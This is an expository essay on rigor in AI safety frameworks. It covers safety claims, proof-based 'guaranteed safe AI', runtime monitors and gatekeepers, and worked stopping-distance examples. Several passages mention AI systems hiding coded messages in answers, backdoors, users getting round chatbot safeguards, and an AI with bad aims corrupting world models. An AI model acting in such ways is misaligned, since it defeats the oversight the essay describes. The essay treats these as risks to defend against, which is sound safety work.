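# Proof, Physics or Testing: What Makes an AI Safety Framework Rigorous

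## What a safety claim says and how it can be supported

A safety framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that a developer or regulator uses to decide which claims about a system's safety need support and what evidence is enough. Some engineers derive a system's safety from a mathematical or physical model, as a bridge designer calculates a load. Others test the system and infer from the results how it will behave in use. Still others write a structured argument that draws on both methods. They disagree about how much each method can establish. This matters most for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, because nobody can yet calculate in advance how such a model will behave.

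### The parts of a safety claim

The claim "It is safe" is hard to test as it stands. In everyday speech, "safe" suggests that nothing can go wrong, which is true of no product. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and what counts as tolerable depends on a society's values. The guide advises drafters to replace the word "safe" with the objective wherever they can. For example, a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one, and a laboratory can measure slip resistance.

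A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use, will not cause a given harm more often than a given rate. The system includes more than the model, so a language model with a filter on its answers is a different system from the same model without one. The use includes the surroundings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts a definition from older safety-critical industries, where engineers argue that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". ISO/IEC would add any misuse that the maker could readily have predicted. The rate needs a unit, such as hours of driving or millions of conversations, so that it can be compared with other rates.

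*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make a vague safety claim testable. It starts with a claim from a published template, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which nobody can refute without first settling what "unacceptable" means. The paper's alternative is to claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated financial loss or number of deaths is no higher than a stated percentage. Specifying these numbers makes the claim possible to refute and defines what a tester needs to count.

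The last part is confidence, which is easy to confuse with the rate. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose predictions of sun have failed one time in 20. The forecaster can be 95% confident in the forecast, but the 95% describes how reliable such forecasts are, not the weather. Similarly, a developer might claim that a system causes some harm at most once in a million uses, and be 60% or 99% sure of that claim. High confidence is hard to reach. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a fragment of a safety argument with only seven components, all of which had to hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95).

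### Two senses of "safety framework"

In its broad sense, "safety framework" covers any rules for deciding which safety claims a system needs and what evidence is sufficient to support them. This includes engineering standards such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which set the amount of assurance work according to the level of risk. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

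The narrow sense of "AI safety framework" comes from the documents that AI developers wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" as a set of protocols that an AI developer writes for itself, typically as if-then commitments to take certain safety or security measures if a model reaches a certain threshold. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These documents deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

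California has made the practice a legal duty for the largest developers. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines the harm precisely, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But it describes the rate only as "foreseeable and material", sets no level of confidence, and leaves each developer to define its own thresholds. The 2025 update found that many of the companies' documents do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their possible impact in the world. A threshold without that link marks what a model can do in a test but leaves open how often harm would follow.

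### Four kinds of support

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. People use quite different kinds of arguments to make that connection.

A safety claim often rests only on a rule of thumb, or heuristic, which has worked so far but which nobody derived from an understood mechanism. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping distances* tells English drivers to leave at least a two-second gap to the vehicle in front on faster roads, and at least double that in the wet. A driver can follow this rule without thinking about friction. AI developers also use rules of thumb, such as placing standing instructions ahead of every conversation. This gives what Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls "a measure of control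 over behavior", but it doesn't guarantee that the answers will be right.

A measured regularity gives firmer support. Researchers have recorded the same relation many times and know the range over which it held, so they can predict new cases within that range and, with luck, some way beyond it. The best-known regularities in AI are the scaling laws, which relate a neural network's error at the end of training to its size and the amount of computation and data used to train it. The relation is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the error that training can remove by roughly the same factor. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that these laws have held across many orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast the final error before they pay for the training run. It is much less clear why the laws hold, and researchers are still revising their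 exact form.

A proof from axioms starts with a model of the system and a property it should have, then shows that the property follows from the model. In model checking, a program searches the states the model can reach for one that violates the property. Theorem proving derives the property from the axioms by steps of logic. Given the axioms, the proof leaves no doubt about untested cases. But it applies to a simplified description of the system that keeps only what bears on the property, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls a "property-specific abstraction". Some researchers want to build whole AI systems around such proofs.

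A derivation from physical law has the same logical form as a proof from axioms, and the term "first-principles derivation" covers both, but their premises differ. An axiom can be anything its author stipulates, whereas Newton's laws of motion are supported by centuries of observation, which has also shown much about where they stop being accurate.

### A robot on a wet floor

A single safety claim can combine these kinds of support. Suppose a delivery robot drives through a building at 2 m/s. Its sensors and computer need 0.2 seconds to detect a person and apply the brakes, which then slow it at 4 m/s². How much clear floor does it need ahead of it to stop in time?

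During the delay the robot covers speed times time, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. From then on it slows evenly to a halt. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/2a, here 4/8 = 0.5 m. The total is

d = vt + v²/2a = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 m.

Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes can slow the robot at only 2 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 1 m, and the robot needs 1.4 m to stop. The formula gives this result without a crash test. It also shows that a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s on the wet floor would stop in about 0.86 m, which is within the old distance.

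The formula is a derivation and holds for any robot that brakes evenly on a level floor, but the 4 and the 2 depend on rubber, floor polish and water, so someone has to measure them. Road engineers also rely on measurements. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, the Texas transport department's guidance on how far ahead drivers must be able to see, adds a reaction distance to a braking distance, as the robot formula does. Its recommended deceleration is 11.2 feet per second squared (3.4 m/s²) because about 90% of drivers brake harder than that, so the figure does not cover about one driver in ten.

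Such measurements also don't transfer well from one setting to another. The British Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* says stopping distances at least double in wet weather. But the US road safety agency's *Consumer Braking Information* reports average peak friction of 0.89 to 0.95 on dry asphalt and 0.85 to 0.88 on wet asphalt, a loss of about a tenth at most. Those figures came from towing a skid trailer over asphalt in good condition. A robot maker who applied that result to a polished hospital corridor would get a wrong answer even with a correct formula.

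### Physics from both directions

The robot is a reason to be wary of any sharp contrast between "physics-based" and "heuristic" safety. *Is AI Physical?* (Greenspan, 2025) describes two ways physicists work. In the "empirics first" approach, researchers gather observations, find patterns and build up towards laws. In the *ab initio* approach, they derive new results from first principles, which requires an existing framework of theory and experiment. Fields alternate between the two. Standards of evidence vary even within physics, as Tess Smidt of MIT writes in *Daedalus*.

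The two labels name the ends of a range, and a method can move between them. For example, mechanics explains a good part of the two-second gap. If two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs only the distance it covers before its driver reacts. Both that distance and a two-second gap grow in proportion to speed. Mechanics also shows where the rule fails. If the car in front hits a wall and stops dead, a follower at 30 m/s has a gap of 60 m but needs 75 m to stop, even if it brakes instantly at 6 m/s².

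A method's place on this range depends on more than how well it predicts. Greenspan gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, circles upon circles, which predicted the motions of the planets about as well as Kepler's laws did, though only Kepler's account later fitted with Newtonian gravity. She thinks AI research is in an empirical phase, with scaling laws and some theory of toy models but no framework yet for deriving results from first principles.

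### A claim with no formula

AI companies now have to claim, for example, that a certain chatbot, open to the public with its filters switched on, will not give an untrained person dangerous help with a biological weapon more than once in a hundred million conversations. This claim specifies the system, use, harm and rate. But nobody has found a set of measurable quantities, like v, t and a for the robot, from which the rate of dangerous answers can be derived.

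Developers have every number in the network and every line of the code, but Nguyen argues that prediction still fails, mainly because the systems are so hard to understand. Existing theory does not specify in advance the conditions under which a network will stay reliable, and there is no robust general way to tell when an input lies outside what the training data covered. Scaling laws do not fill the gap, because they forecast average error on text, not how often a model explains how to culture a pathogen. People also deliberately look for wording that gets past the safeguards.

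Developers therefore rely on tests, which have sometimes been inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they were unable to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check a system in two ways. Verification is checking that the system meets its written specification, and validation is checking that the specification and the assumptions behind it fit the real world and the real need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed this as two questions, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats.

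Suppose the robot's specification requires it to stop within 1 m from full speed on a dry floor. It stops in 0.9 m, so it passes verification, whether by calculation or on a test track. But if the hospital mops its corridors every morning, the robot fails validation, because the specification doesn't cover wet floors.

According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, verification compares a product with a list of "shall" statements, while validation compares it with its intended purpose in its intended environment. Both can use test, analysis, inspection and demonstration, so verification is not the same as proof, nor validation the same as testing. A proof from axioms can verify a product very well, but it cannot validate the product alone, because a deduction inside a model cannot reveal what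 the model left out. Tests can also verify without validating. For example, a developer can verify that a chatbot refuses all 500 questions on a list of dangerous ones, but validating the list requires showing that those refusals predict what happens when strangers ask their own questions. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of benchmark results alone to reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

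### Three kinds of rigor

Both sides in arguments over AI safety often call their own method the rigorous one. Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor is clarity about terms and founding assumptions. Epistemic rigor is the standard for scientific knowledge, which he judges by whether results can be reproduced, predicted and explained. Operational rigor is the ability to build and run systems that reliably meet a defined standard of performance, through testing, monitoring and sound design.

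Specifying a safety claim is conceptual work, and operational and epistemic rigor have no definite target without it. A heuristic provides operational rigor at most, and only if someone tracks how well it performs. Tests and benchmarks provide it more systematically. A measured regularity provides partial epistemic rigor, because other people can reproduce it and use it to make predictions, but it doesn't explain why the pattern holds. A derivation from physical law can meet all three epistemic standards if someone has measured its inputs in the right place. Proof is harder to classify. It requires conceptual rigor from the start, because the axioms and the property to be proved must be exact. Nguyen counts mathematical proof among the epistemic standards, but he discusses the formal verification of neural networks as a possible aid to operational rigor. He notes that verification methods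 either scale poorly to modern networks or work only where people can specify correct behaviour precisely.

According to Nguyen, operational rigor in aeronautics keeps aircraft within limits that theory already explains. AI mostly has no such theory, and operational rigor "substitutes for" understanding. This has worked very well for making systems more capable, but Nguyen thinks it will not be enough for alignment, the task of making AI systems act on their designers' values or for people's benefit. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, including in conditions its training never covered. Nguyen's own example of medicine is awkward for this view, because doctors get reliable results from treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand. But they get those results by watching many patients, some of whom are harmed, and a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe cannot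 collect evidence that way.

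## The case for proof from a model of the world

Regulators expect makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors to show in advance that a serious failure is very unlikely, rather than wait for accidents to reveal which designs are dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to do the same. The paper has 17 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made a more sweeping case for mathematical proof in 2023. It calls for AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that, relative to an explicit model of the world, a system will cause a given harm with a probability of at most one in a million.

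### Why passing tests is not enough

Testers can find faults in a system, but they can't show that it has none. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker needs only one input that the testers missed, and may be better at searching than they were. In the worst case, someone has planted a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave, and finding it can be as hard as breaking a code.

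Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, explains why engineers learn more from testing ordinary machines than from testing neural networks. Suppose a program multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, any of the other entries may still be wrong. A pocket calculator that passes the same tests earns far more trust, because engineers have a simple theory of how it multiplies every pair of numbers, and the tests support that theory. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, with billions of connection strengths in place of the entries, so that passing a test is evidence only about the case tested.

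That goes too far. If the tester drew the 120 pairs at random from those users enter, a table that was wrong on more than 2.5% of the pairs users enter would have failed at least one test about 95% of the time. But this inference fails when users start entering different numbers, or when somebody looks for the wrong entries on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. A million miles without an intervention is good evidence about the next million in the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Powerful AI is also likely to change its surroundings.

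The paper uses bridges as its historical example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. The paper attributes this improvement to a better theory of structures, though better materials must account for some of it.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind needs three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and issues a certificate that others can audit. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, for example that a robot never receives a command to exceed 2 m/s. It can't check that the robot never hits anyone, because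 that also depends on the robot's surroundings.

The difficulty varies enormously between tasks. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. The world model only has to describe which inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI system that screens DNA sequences and rejects any that could be used to make something harmful. Its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is a large part of biology.

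Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from Level 0, where the assumptions are buried in the training data, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. In between come an opaque learned simulator (Level 1), machine-learned causal models that people can test against known science (Level 2), and models that human experts have fully audited (Level 3). Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, which is a much more disputed ambition. Specifications have a similar scale, from none at all, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. The scale for verifiers shows most clearly how a test differs from a guarantee:

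| Level | What the verifier does | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | No guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, at first improvised, then standardised, then filled in at random from templates | The system passed these tests |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failure, at Level 5 with access to the system's internal states | The search found no failure, or found some |
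| 6–7 | Samples inputs in a way that would cover all of them if it ran for ever | An estimate that would become correct in the limit |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | A bound after a finite run |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | Failure is at most this likely, relative to the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same limit, open to human checking |

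The paper calls for a verifier at Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But a strong verifier can't make up for a poor world model, since a Level 9 proof about an opaque simulator establishes facts only about the simulator. In a simple case from the paper, a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000, even though the proof has no flaw.

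### Sound overapproximation

A guarantee requires a sound overapproximation, which is a model that includes every outcome that can happen and may include some that can't. A model of a hospital corridor can meet this requirement even though no such model can be exact.

At 2 m/s, the delivery robot needs 0.9 m to stop on a dry floor and 1.4 m on a wet one. An engineer might assume an average deceleration of 3 m/s² and calculate a stopping distance of about 1.07 m. That is a fair estimate over a mix of dry and wet days, but too short whenever the floor is wet.

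Alternatively, the engineer can give each quantity a range. The speed is at most 2.1 m/s, the delay at most 0.25 seconds, and the deceleration anywhere between 2 and 4 m/s². The model makes no claim about which values will occur or how likely they are. The longest stopping distance it allows is

d = 2.1 × 0.25 + 2.1²/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.53 + 1.10 = 1.63 m.

A robot with 1.63 m of clear floor ahead will therefore stop in time for every combination within the ranges. The longest delay may never coincide with the wettest floor, in which case the distance is longer than necessary but the guarantee still holds. The extra distance makes the robot less useful, because in a busy corridor it will keep stopping for people it could safely have approached. If somebody spills oil and the brakes can slow the robot at only 1 m/s², the model has left out a real condition and the proof no longer applies.

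Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, applied the same idea to biology in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic, Andrew Dickson, had argued that nobody could predict whether a new virus is dangerous without simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Ammann replied that guaranteeing no infection only requires checking every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She admits that the wider defence system she would build on this check is beyond current technology. The check would also have to catch every real interaction, which is harder than predicting most of them correctly.

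### A monitor and a backup controller

Something still has to detect the oil. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor, a program that compares what the system observes with what the world model predicted. Each time the robot brakes, the monitor measures the deceleration. A reading of 1 m/s² is outside the range the model predicts, so the monitor hands over to a simpler backup controller that limits the robot to 0.5 m/s. At that speed it can stop within 0.25 m even on oil. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because just switching off the main controller would be dangerous in, say, a moving car. However, the monitor can detect the oil only when the robot brakes on it, so if the robot is braking for a patient the first time this happens, the handover comes too late.

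In the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, safety depends even more on the backup. Nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe. At every step, a checker calculates whether the backup could still rescue the system if the main controller carried on for two more steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at the next step. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Two steps cover at most 0.42 m and emergency braking needs 1.63 m, so the main controller can take any action until a person standing still is 2.05 m away. The proof only has to cover the brakes and the next fraction of a second, so the main controller could be a neural network that nobody understands.

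Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, approves of runtime monitoring but has said that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He would be right about an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on a world model, monitoring is needed to check that the model still fits.

### Checking the network or checking its output

A verifier can examine a neural network itself, or it can examine each output before the output takes effect. Proposals for "provably safe AI" may mean either, but for large networks, examining the network itself is much harder than examining its outputs.

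To prove something about a network, a verifier can start with a range of inputs and calculate the range of values each unit could take. These ranges soon become too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units both copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges has to allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this error can build up until the final bound is useless. In the most common type of network, each unit is either on or off, and the verifier can get exact answers by checking every combination of the units whose state is undecided. But thirty such units give 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

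The size of network that people can verify depends on the property and on how many units remain undecided. People can verify narrow, precisely stated properties of small networks, but verifying any property resembling "never helps to make a weapon" is out of reach for large language models. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of large models completely intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees. She has in mind guarantees about a world model, which might contain small networks but nothing close to the size of a large language model.

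Learned certificates offer a middle course for networks that control machinery. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes them. A classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that falls at every step until the system settles in a safe state. If a checker can confirm that the quantity always falls, the system must settle, whatever else happens inside the controller. An AI system can find such a function, which is much harder than checking it.

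Checking outputs removes the need to analyse the network. The AI system proposes a program or a plan together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a gatekeeper lets it through only if the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues say the program that checks the proof can be a few hundred lines long, so people need to trust only those lines and the specification. They compare this to chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. A model of what an action will do may likewise be simpler than the system that chose the action. They also summarise Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extend the proofs down to sensors and chips, because attackers have broken into verified software through the hardware it runs on.

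A very capable system might still hide something harmful inside an answer that passes the check, such as a coded message in how a program is written. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or stay silent, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most useful tasks have many acceptable answers, and for those she suggests a weaker limit on how much information the system's choice of answer can carry.

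### What Bengio's group proved

A gatekeeper for less tidy tasks needs some way to predict harm. The obvious candidate is another AI model, but that model might have dangerous tendencies of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to make such tendencies unlikely. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio leads, presented the work as a "formal safety case" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), though the paper calls its arguments "semi-formal".

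The model, called the Predictor, gives probabilities for statements about the world. Its training data mostly record that somebody claimed something, and only measurements, computations and proofs appear as facts. The Predictor is therefore trained to explain why people say what they say, rather than to talk like them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and some starting assumptions by the rules of probability. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. In use, a guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

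A Predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if it raises the risk of that harm too far despite the guardrail, which would happen if it kept underestimating the harm. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces one. Sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every stage of training,

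P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof takes only a few lines. In each band the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is also at most C × R. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, so those two numbers are invented. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. As they point out, the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure depends on it. A network with one systematic blind spot,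 say for slow manipulation, could make most of those errors together. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors if there is no signal about consequences. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within a band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

The paper acknowledges other limits. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, malicious queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting. It measures risk by the Bayesian posterior, so the guarantee also misses any hazard about which the data contain too little information. The designers must also specify the harmful event and show that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect Predictor. The paper lists requirements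 for the step that separates claims from facts but supplies no finished algorithm. The group has turned a vague worry about hidden goals into two quantities that people can argue about, but it hasn't yet produced a numerical safety claim.

### Objections and replies

Dickson's main objection is that mathematical guarantees apply to the model, not the world. Engineers verified the design of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of a complicated system in enough detail. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but she answers that a model doesn't need complete data if it only sets limits on a quantity. She adds that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about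 the world, which are usually less visible.

This is a good answer wherever somebody can find limits that are both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is absurd to claim that this is feasible for realistic problems, and wants to see a demonstration. Ammann's example doesn't quite provide one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But as she says, the simplification has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful without showing that it is sound.

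Proponents also argue that engineers rarely need a complete definition of "harm", which critics say nobody can write. Engineers can specify which states a particular system must avoid, or merely require that the backup controller can always recover. AI tools can search a draft specification for gaps, and outsiders can inspect it more easily than principles that a company trains into a model. This approach suits an electricity grid, where the dangerous states are known, but Ammann concedes that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety.

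Much of the difficulty in modelling the world comes from people. Worden argues that an AI system can have unforeseen effects on the social world as much as on the physical one, so a world model has to include both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as free to do anything within a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set. This works for a robot in a corridor, because there is a limit to how fast people can move. But a person might do almost anything after reading a paragraph written by an AI, and a gatekeeper that took every possibility into account would block nearly every paragraph.

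Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. The proposed remedy is to renew them, with the system running for a limited time and then going into a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period. This is enough for the robot, which can always stop. It is weaker against harms that build up slowly. Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a larger effect, so someone has to set a risk budget for the whole period and prove that the individual steps stay within it.

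The disagreement is partly about how much the supporters promise. Dickson takes them to be promising failure rates of zero. That is a fair reading of some of Tegmark and Omohundro's language in 2023, but Ammann says that a proof can equally well establish a limit such as a 1% chance of overheating. Dickson also asks, more practically, how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular system, but Ammann acknowledges that the buyer would still need to trust the hardware.

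Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about the debate as a whole is harder to answer. He says supporters talk about powerful general AI when they explain why guarantees matter, but about closed and well-understood domains when they explain why guarantees are feasible. Ammann does aim at very capable systems, including ones that could manipulate people, and would keep them contained and release only verified outputs. She thinks many narrow uses could add up to a large benefit, especially if they protect power grids, water supplies and software from attack. That is a strong argument for using proof in those places, but it doesn't provide a safety guarantee for a company that wants to sell a general-purpose assistant.

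### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been putting these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple led it at first. The original aim was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that such AI should be used only through a gatekeeper.

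Progress in AI made that plan outdated. In November 2025, ARIA said it had cancelled a project to train specialised AI for the programme because it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive "soon by default" (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, writes that £18 million moved from that project to mathematical tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

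ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight projects on software and hardware security. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, which it had wanted to use to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than an open chat service. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and it says events have proved this wrong. Some earlier work on physical systems continues, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

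Both sides can find support in this. The critics said proof would work best for software, and the new money has gone to software. The supporters had bet that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and it did so sooner than the agency had planned for.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 the labour needed for proofs was a serious objection to relying on them. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that strong guarantees even for simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work. Engineers had built a fully verified operating-system kernel, seL4, but few organisations had the resources to do the same. Ammann reported that the success rate of AI provers on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By 2026 AI systems could write long proofs that a proof checker accepts. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such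 a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

AI has also multiplied the amount of code that needs checking. Ammann cites an experiment in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. People can't review code at that rate, so proofs that are easy to produce may become the only practical way to verify much of it.

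A proof checker can't detect a flawed specification. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The developer also needs to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. This gap is easy to spot, but a gap in the specification for a power grid might not be. An AI system that searches hard for the easiest solution is likely to find such gaps.

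Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. Ammann likewise writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme is funding tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in them. AI can also help to draft world models, but she does not want to automate that work fully, because an AI system with bad aims could write them into the model and make every later proof worthless, even though the proof itself was correct.

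## What physics can supply

A proof about a machine is only as reliable as the world model it assumes, and physics provides the most reliable world models engineers have. But people use "physics-based safety" to mean several things. It can mean a model of how a machine moves, like the stopping-distance formula for the delivery robot, or a physical limit, such as a motor too weak to break a bone. It can also mean a theory of how AI systems learn that borrows its mathematics from physics. Models of motion and limits on force can support claims about injuries, but the theories of learning have so far mostly supported claims about a network's average error.

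### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for how much room a self-driving car must leave and what it must do when it has too little. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident, because a car with others on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it. It is a mathematical interpretation of the legal "duty of care", under which drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other's mistakes.

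One rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car accelerates at a for the ρ seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at b, the gentlest braking the rules allow.

If the rear car starts at speed v, it covers vρ + ½aρ² during the response and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Stopping from there takes another (v + aρ)²/2b. The front car starts at speed u and travels u²/2B before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

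d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if that comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time. The rear car can brake at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 m before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m. For these inputs, the derivation closely agrees with the two-second rule, which gives 40 m at this speed.

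Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to cover a whole drive. They call a situation dangerous when the gap between the cars is smaller than d. The cars can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When they enter one, the rear car has its response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of d, the gap is still just large enough for it to do this without a collision. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation in the drive.

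*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks this proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper's proof relies on the condition that, throughout the drive, the point where the rear car could stop is never beyond the point where the front car could stop. The paper also derives runtime monitors that report when the proof no longer applies.

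The resulting safety claim is strong but conditional. The rear car will not hit the front car if it measures the gap and speeds correctly, responds within ρ and can brake at b, and if the front car never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards.

### The numbers that go into the formula

Suppose worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². The safe distance rises from 40.4 m to about 59 m. If the car still keeps the original distance, it will hit the stationary car in front at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. The formula is still correct, but the braking value put into it is wrong by 1 m/s². Similarly, the tsunami at Fukushima was higher than the maximum engineers had calculated.

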